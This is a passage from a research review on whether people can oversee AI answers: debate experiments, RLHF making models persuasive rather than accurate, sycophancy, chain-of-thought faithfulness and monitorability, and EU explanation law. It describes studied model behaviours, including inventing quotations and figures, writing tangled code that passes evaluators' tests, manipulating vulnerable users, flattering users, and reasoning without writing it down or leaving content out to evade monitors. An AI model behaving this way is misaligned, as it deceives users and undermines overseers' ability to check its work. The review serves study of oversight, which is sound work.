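Two recent experiments tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. Before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, the judges decided whether scientific claims about the disease were true. Sessions took about eleven minutes. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and the models had reference material to cite.

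Carro and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked non-experts about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge in the debate experiments read only one debate. Some judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Experiment | Format | Right before | Right after |
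|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Based on the breakdown that Rahman and colleagues publish, judges in consultancy ended up with the consultant's answer in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong (d′ = 0.67, c = −0.66). They were too ready to accept, given that the consultant was wrong half the time. But even with the best possible threshold, judges with that d′ would have been right only about 63% of the time. With debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time, so debate seems to have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones rather than only making them stricter.

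Consultancy lowered accuracy mainly among judges who had started with the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, these judges switched to it 51% of the time, and those with mainstream views did so about 60% of the time. Across all sessions with mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies moved the judge from a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges were right 69.0% of the time after debates and 64.3% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

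Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, here on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges' score after consultancies.

The experiment by Carro and colleagues (2026) is weaker evidence than its 16-point gain suggests. Judges in the debate group were right only 41.3% of the time at first. If the debates had merely made them abandon their old beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at 51.3%, so guessing could not have raised its accuracy. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy has a margin of error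 of about 15 points.

Carro and colleagues (2026) also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the rise was not statistically significant. Results were mixed when language models acted as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall may be due to chance.

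### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In both experiments, the experimenters told the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes the two formats easy to compare, but people would be unlikely to keep using an adviser that was wrong so often. A real overseer would normally hear from a model that argues for the answer it rates most likely, which researchers call "open consultancy".

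The acceptance rates from Rahman and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. If judges kept the same rates with a consultant that was right in a share p of cases, they would be right at the rate

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p).

Judges' accuracy with a consultant reaches debate's 70.1% when the consultant is right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that is right 80% of the time, judges would score about 75%. They would probably do better if they knew the consultant's record, since accepting every answer would give them 80%.

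A fair test of debate therefore has to compare it with open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it chose, and with accepting that answer outright. Recchia and colleagues report that even open consultancy is hard to beat reliably, both in their own work and in an earlier study that used language models as judges.

Consultancy with assigned answers is artificial, but it shows what happens when a capable model argues for something false, which the realistic version can't. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, judges accepted the false answer in 63% of the sessions where the model argued for one. This matters because an overseer can't assume that a model is right 80% of the time on the questions where she most needs to check it, or that it is always trying to be right. Debate is most valuable as protection against a model that argues for false answers, and an overseer with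 good evidence that a model is accurate needs it less.

### Judges who already know the AI's answer

Judges in debate experiments normally don't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly, but overseers usually do, because they have been asked to approve that answer. Recchia and colleagues argue that this knowledge invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who assumes that the model is competent may read both sides of a debate as support for its answer.

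In their first study, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking with it freely, and the others started with the conversation. Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. Because GPT-4 got three times as many questions right as wrong, a drop in people's accuracy on the questions it got right would cancel a gain three times as large on the ones it got wrong.

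In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then checked them online. Half also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This complicates the advice Walsh passes on from the consultants study, to check a model's claims outside the chat. Someone who searches for support for a claim can often find some, so the analyst may do better to search for evidence that the peak will come late.

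One proposed remedy is to use several judges so that their biases partly cancel out. In experiments by Carro and colleagues (2026), a weighted vote among human judges was the most accurate group method, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Using several judges helps less if they share a bias, as they might if they all knew the AI's answer and expected it to be right.

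### Arguments that nobody can refute

Debate depends on the honest side being able to point out the flaw in the other's argument. A debater can prevent this by making an argument with so many steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one, even with good reason to think the conclusion is false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater supports the flu forecast with a hundred-step calculation of how the strain will spread between age groups. The opponent's own analysis points to a late peak, but finding the faulty step would take far more work than writing the calculation did. The analyst must then weigh a detailed case against an objection without specifics.

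In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a reply called prover–estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how probable each one is and doesn't have to refute any of them. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the hundred steps are independent and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being right, the whole calculation has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99 to the power of 100). The estimator can cast doubt on the conclusion this way without knowing where the error is.

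The mathematical proof behind the proposal assumes stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer much. Long chains of reasoning can violate this assumption. If a chain has 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is about 37% when each step has a 99% chance, but about 90% when each has a 99.9% chance. Few people could say which estimate was better for a step they had only just read.

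The experiments with human judges barely test this problem. Carro and colleagues (2026) limited debaters to 100 words per turn, and the debates in both experiments lasted three rounds, so each debater had at most 300 words, too few to hide a flaw very deeply. The limit protects the judge, but it also excludes any correct answer that takes longer to justify.

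## Does training on human approval make AI rationales persuasive rather than accurate?

The model behind the flu forecast learned to write its paragraph partly from people's ratings. Most chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict their ratings. The first model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly.

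Raters often have only a few minutes and no answer key. They may reward an answer for being right, but also for detail and a confident tone, which readers take for knowledge. The problem is worse with forecasts. A rater in December can't know when flu admissions will peak, so they can rate only the written rationale.

### How often raters must err

Suppose a model can give either a right answer in plain prose or a wrong answer that reads better. Suppose also that raters who check the facts choose the right answer, while those who don't check choose the better-written one 80% of the time. If a share v of raters check, raters choose the wrong answer in (1 − v) × 0.8 of the comparisons, which is more than half whenever fewer than 37.5% of them check.

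Training can turn a narrow majority into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, the model maximises its reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from how it originally wrote. If raters prefer the wrong answer in a share q of comparisons, the best strategy for the model gives

odds of the wrong answer after training = odds before × (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time before training, raters prefer that answer to the right one 60% of the time, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of the wrong answer rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, so the model gives it 86% of the time. If raters had preferred the right answer 60% of the time, the wrong one would have almost disappeared. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the example shows how much can depend on whether raters prefer the wrong answer more or less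 than half the time.

Often the model doesn't know the right answer, and both of the answers that raters compare are wrong. Raters can then reward only the quality of the writing. This training makes the model's mistakes more convincing without making it less accurate, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will see no change.

### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the answers from before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether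 a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

The reading model was trained with one of two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem. That reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

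| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, while approval of their answers rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three experiments. If we treat accuracy as constant, then for every 100 answers they judged, evaluators accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones. The number of right answers they accepted fell by about 5 in the first experiment, rose by 1 in the second and stayed the same in the third. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more right answers too, so they seem to have become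 worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, their judgments ended up correct only 41.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model before training defended the wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. After training, it defended the same answer with invented quotations full of dollar figures, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer.

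The programs became more misleading in a different way. After training, their logic was more tangled and harder to read, so evaluators stopped trying to follow it and relied on a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. So training on approval favours whatever evaluators accept, even if it isn't fluent. These student evaluators accepted code that passed simple tests and was too much trouble to read.

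There are two reasons to be careful with the reading results. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. The paper also lists the model's training input as the question and the two options, without the passage. The model therefore couldn't learn to read the passage more carefully, so it had to rely more on persuasion to earn reward than a model given the passage would.

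Wen and colleagues partly answered this question with a control in which they rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy went up, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The models could therefore have learned to be more accurate, but the imperfect rewards did not train them to. In the control, however, the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said that they were unsure.

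Later work supports the general mechanism more than the size of the effect. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest, even when only 2% were vulnerable. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. In consultancy experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This also supports the mechanism, although the experiments involved no training on approval.

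### Telling people what they already think

A model can also win approval by telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI attributed this to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because small-scale tests with users had looked good.

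Other developers have the same incentive. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. The questions were about personal conflicts, where answers are harder to score as right or wrong than forecasts are.

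Sycophancy weakens one of the few kinds of evidence an overseer gets without extra work, which is whether the model agrees with her. In the earlier example, where she and the model made independent mistakes, the model was right about 85% of the time when they agreed. Suppose she tells the model her view first, and it switches to that view in 40% of the cases where it would have disagreed. When they agree, the model is then right only about 74% of the time, and it will also give her a fluent paragraph supporting her view. She can still form her own opinion before she sees the forecast, but she should not tell the model what it is.

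### More persuasive, less accurate

In the largest experiment on persuasion and accuracy, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate.

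The most persuasive models used many facts and figures in their replies, and more of those claims were wrong. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, since a model that has to produce many claims quickly may just run out of true ones. Either way, a paragraph dense with figures looks well supported and gives an overseer more to check.

Ordinary RLHF rewards answers that people like, while Hackenburg and colleagues rewarded changes of opinion. These goals can differ, since a user who asks for a recipe, for example, has no opinion to change. The two goals are most similar when the user has to decide whether to believe the model, as every overseer does.

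### Does the rationale report where the answer came from?

A rationale can also mislead by wrongly describing how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what produced the prediction. The most promising place to look for faithfulness is a model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought mention what changed their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were on average longer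 than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding a model for right answers made it more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off below 30%.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. On harder problems it may need to write out its working to get the answer at all, and then it can't easily leave out the important steps. How reassuring this is depends on how hard a problem has to be before the model needs written working.

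The length of task that AI models can do without written reasoning has grown quickly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model gets right half the time under this condition. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, suggests 15 to 40 minutes for that newer model. That estimate is shaky. The model got nearly everything right on ten of the test sets, so the researchers had to assume that it would fail at ten imaginary sets of longer tasks. Without that assumption, the estimate is two and a half hours. One critic would say only that it is above eight minutes. The figure also varies enormously by task, from about 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours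 for spotting sabotage in a log of an AI agent's actions.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in its own tests, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take those students about six minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than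 expected.

The flu analyst has twenty minutes. A current model could do all the work she could do in that time without writing any of it down, if forecasting resembles competition maths in this respect, which nobody has shown. The rationale she reads could then be written separately from the work that produced the forecast.

Human ratings are probably not the main cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the growth in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture. The relationship with pretraining is strong enough that *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading developers to publish it for their own models. OpenAI also found a separate problem, which is that reinforcement learning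 and training on text from other models can each make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. About a year earlier, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not make models materially harder to monitor. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because the newer one relies on indirect measures that it describes as imperfect.

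Approval could still affect the reasoning even if developers reward only the final answer, because the same network writes both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training answers to look good to a reward model could influence the reasoning in this way. This is a conjecture, with less evidence behind it than the effect of pretraining.

### Unfaithful is not the same as wrong

Whether a rationale is faithful doesn't determine whether it is a good argument. The table shows four things that might happen if the analyst mentions in her question that her director expects an early peak.

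| | The reasons are true | The reasons are false |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Vaccination is down, and the model based its forecast on that | The model misread the vaccination figures and cites them as it read them |
| Unfaithful | The model followed the director, then cites a real fall in vaccination | The model followed the director, then invents a fall in vaccination |

Misreading the figures is a serious error, but if the model honestly reports the figures it relied on, the overseer can check them and throw out the forecast if they are wrong. Checking will only reassure her if the model actually followed the director and then cited a real fall in vaccination as its reason.

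Whether a model settled on its answer before finding reasons doesn't matter for a maze or a mathematical proof, but it does for a forecast, which rests on a balance of evidence. The model can pick out the true facts that favour its answer. Suppose it can find three true facts for an early peak in 95% of the winters when one is coming and in 90% of the winters when one isn't. Three true facts then raise the odds of an early peak from 3 to 1 to only about 3.2 to 1. Wen and colleagues saw this kind of selection in the reading task, where the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage in support of wrong answers.

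A chain of thought can be easy to read and complete without being faithful, which means reflecting how the model actually reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer), and treats faithfulness as a separate question. An overseer checking a single answer mostly needs legibility and coverage. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the model's future answers, because the process that actually produces them may be wrong even if the stated reasoning looks sound.

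Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a way to train for something close to faithfulness. They add a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output, which helps a reader predict the answer. The method needs no answer key or human ratings. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning other training had made less revealing, for example by compressing it, and it also helped with models that had not been degraded. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a one-sided argument for an early peak could still earn it by showing the reader what the forecast will be.

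### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

The control experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests a remedy, which is to reward models for being right. But this requires questions with known answers and does nothing to make the rationale useful. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that training a model only to get school maths problems right could make its solutions harder for people to check.

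Their alternative, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, is a game between a strong model and a much smaller one:

1. The small model, called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The strong model learns to play a "helpful" prover, which earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. It also learns to play a "sneaky" prover, which earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
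4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike ordinary approval training, this method includes a sneaky prover. In RLHF, a model that finds a trick for getting wrong answers past the reward model keeps its reward. Here, the verifier trains on each trick, and the helpful prover has to write in a way that the sneaky prover can't easily imitate.

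The effect carried over to people who had taken no part in the training. As training went on, humans with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same procedure therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, and a developer has to be sure which model it has released.

Training the helpful prover to be easy to check also left it solving fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". By the break-even reasoning used throughout this report, an overseer should accept this loss when the gain in discrimination outweighs the loss in p. That is plausible when she would otherwise accept most errors, and less so when the model is nearly always right. This kind of training also suits school maths better than flu forecasting,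 because every maths problem has a known answer and people can check every step.

### Rewarding answers that survive a critic

Where no answer key exists, developers could base the reward on debate, letting a critic challenge an answer before a judge evaluates it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether this helps a weak judge produce better labels. All the participants were language models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic, running on the same strong model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided after hearing only the proposer.

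The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
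|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected stayed about the same. The judge thus became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, an ability that approval training reduced in the experiments of Wen and colleagues.

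Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic. People who read an AI's rationale instead of examining the case do much the same thing. Because both conditions failed in both pairings, the five pairings can't show which condition matters more.

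A single opening criticism gave the full benefit without any rebuttals, so a developer could skip the rest of the debate and use less computation.

The study did not include training a model on the improved labels, a step that matters because training would still reward some wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. About 23% of the rewarded answers are then wrong. If a critic reduces the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 31%, that share falls to about 19%. Over many rounds of training, the model could learn to make more of the errors that get past both the critic and the judge. Kirchner and colleagues addressed this problem by retraining the verifier on the errors it had missed, but they had an answer key to identify them.

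## Can rationales be required without rewarding rhetoric?

The health authority could avoid persuasive rationales by asking the model for only a probability. But then nobody would notice that the forecast relied on a misreported hospital figure, and the authority would have little to tell a patient who asked why it had cancelled her operation to free up beds. Written reasons help people find faults, contest decisions and settle who was responsible when a decision goes wrong.

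Most of these uses don't require the overseer to read the rationale before she decides. An auditor can read it a month later, and someone refused a loan needs it only after the refusal. An organisation can therefore require a rationale for every prediction and still choose what the overseer sees and when she sees it.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for overseers and affected people. The oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. When a system identifies someone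 remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not require a written rationale or a measurement of how many wrong outputs overseers accept, so a provider might try to comply by warning overseers about automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. Overseers will therefore often face errors that earlier tests missed.

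The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. People have this right when an organisation relies on such a system for a decision that they believe significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A regional flu forecast isn't covered because it isn't a decision about a particular person.

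Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which provides the right to an explanation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but its rules for classifying systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. Article 86 may therefore have little practical effect before then.

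European data protection law already gives people a similar right. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerns a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which personal data it used and how. It said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, and suggested telling customers how different data would have changed the result.

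The court asks for explanations that are faithful as well as clear. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. A customer given an unfaithful explanation would contest the wrong reasons.

In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues that people need explanations to detect mistakes and discrimination, and that the prospect of scrutiny gives companies a reason to use safer systems. It also warns that without clear guidelines the right to explanation could become a formality. Organisations could meet a formal requirement with very little effort by having a language model write a plausible paragraph for every decision.

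### How a reward for confidence distorts a forecast

Requiring a rationale is different from rewarding one, and a little mathematics shows why. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, states a probability q that its answer is right. The usual way to score such a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

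Let p be the forecaster's real belief that the answer is right. (Elsewhere in this report, p is the AI's accuracy.) If the forecaster's reward is the negative of the Brier score, the reward it expects is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Now suppose the forecaster also earns λq for sounding sure, perhaps because readers give higher ratings to confident answers. The expected reward becomes

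−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² + λq.

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q) + λ, which is zero at

q = p + λ/2.

At λ = 0.2, the forecaster reports a belief of 0.7 as 0.8. It reports every belief of 0.9 or more as certainty, so readers can't tell a belief of 0.9 from one of 0.99.

Exaggerating a forecast's chance of being right from 70% to 80% is hard to see in the scores, because it worsens the expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22. But it would lead an analyst who accepts only forecasts with at least a 75% chance of being right to accept one she should reject.

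A bonus for getting forecasts accepted can do more damage. Suppose the analyst accepts any forecast of at least 80%, and the forecaster earns 0.04 for each one she accepts. Reporting 80% when the forecaster believes the probability is p lowers the forecaster's score by (0.8 − p)² on average, so the bonus exceeds the loss for any belief above 60%. A forecast of "80%" could then reflect any belief from 60% to 80%.

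A fixed requirement to give reasons causes none of this. If the forecaster must write a rationale whatever it reports, or receives a grade that doesn't depend on q, the reward changes by the same amount at every q, so honest reporting remains the best strategy.

In practice, it is hard to keep the grade independent of confidence. A model could accurately report its confidence as 70% but write a rationale that sounds 95% sure. Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence closely followed the certainty expressed in a model's wording, so the rationale could mislead the analyst despite the accurate number.

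### Can graders recognise good reasons?

Rewarding well-reasoned rationales would be safe if graders could tell which ones came with accurate forecasts. Forecasting tournaments can test this, because participants often explain their forecasts and the outcomes later become known.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. In its last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of selected rationales on a five-point scale, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. The raters had already made forecasts on the same questions and didn't see the probability that went with each rationale.

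Across 5,190 rationales, the average rating correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. If ratings and accuracy followed bell curves, someone who always chose the forecast with the better-rated rationale from a pair would pick the more accurate one about 52% of the time. Ratings correlated 0.62 with length (measured as the square root of the word count), but forecasts with longer rationales were no more accurate. In a model that combined 50 features with length, extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of a poor forecast, but it had almost no effect on the ratings.

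Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o score each rationale for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. They combined these into a single score by fitting a formula to earlier forecasts with known outcomes. The table compares how this score and human ratings of the same rationales correlate with accuracy, both for single forecasts and for each forecaster's average over many questions. It includes rationales from a second study, whose questions were resolved in 2025.

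| | First study, single forecasts | First study, forecasters | Second study, single forecasts | Second study, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Pattern score | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

Human readers did better in the second study and slightly outperformed the pattern score on single forecasts. They rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may be a better thing to ask than how well it follows a checklist. But the studies also differed in their forecasting questions, forecasters and measure of accuracy.

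The pattern score was better at identifying poor forecasts than at picking out the best ones. In the main analysis of the tournament, accuracy rose steeply across the lowest third of scores and only slightly above that. An overseer could use such a score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but a high score would be a weak reason to accept a forecast.

These results may not apply to language models. The people in the tournament had no reason to imitate the patterns, so a careless forecaster probably wrote a careless rationale. A language model can cite past frequencies and discuss both sides even when its forecast is a guess. If developers rewarded models for the patterns, the score would probably become even less informative.

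### Accountability for results and for reasoning

Psychologists distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for whether they were right, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached a judgment. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that process accountability tends to produce more balanced thinking. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. People who do know the person's views tend to adopt them, as a sycophantic model adopts a user's.

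In a later experiment, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read their comments more accurate. Forecasters accountable for both forecast better than those accountable for reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for accuracy alone.

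A language model may not respond to accountability as people do, but the experiment suggests rewarding forecasts for accuracy and rationales for making their readers more accurate.

### Scoring first and showing the record

The simplest way to keep rhetoric out of the score is to record each prediction before anyone reads the reasons. The health authority would store the model's probability with a time stamp, wait for the outcome and calculate the Brier score from the two. It could then choose between models by their scores, so a less accurate model wouldn't win because it writes better.

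Past accuracy is a good guide to which forecasters to trust. When Karvetski and colleagues followed 990 cases of tournament forecasters from one season to the next, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the pattern score. It was much less useful for single forecasts, where its correlation was 0.13. An analyst can use a track record to decide which model to consult, but it is little help in judging whether today's forecast is one of that model's mistakes.

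Building a useful record also takes time. If one model is right 85% of the time and another 75%, the authority would need about 120 scored predictions from each before the expected difference exceeded the usual margin of error. The authority should keep a separate record for each type of question, because a model with a good average can still be inaccurate on unusual types.

People may not use an AI's track record even when they are shown it. In the step-by-step puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people knew the AI's past accuracy, but their own accuracy was still far lower, partly because they often kept their own answers.

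The model's probability for each answer is a better guide to a single prediction if it is well calibrated. But showing people these probabilities did not clearly improve their accuracy on either the visual puzzles or the law school questions.

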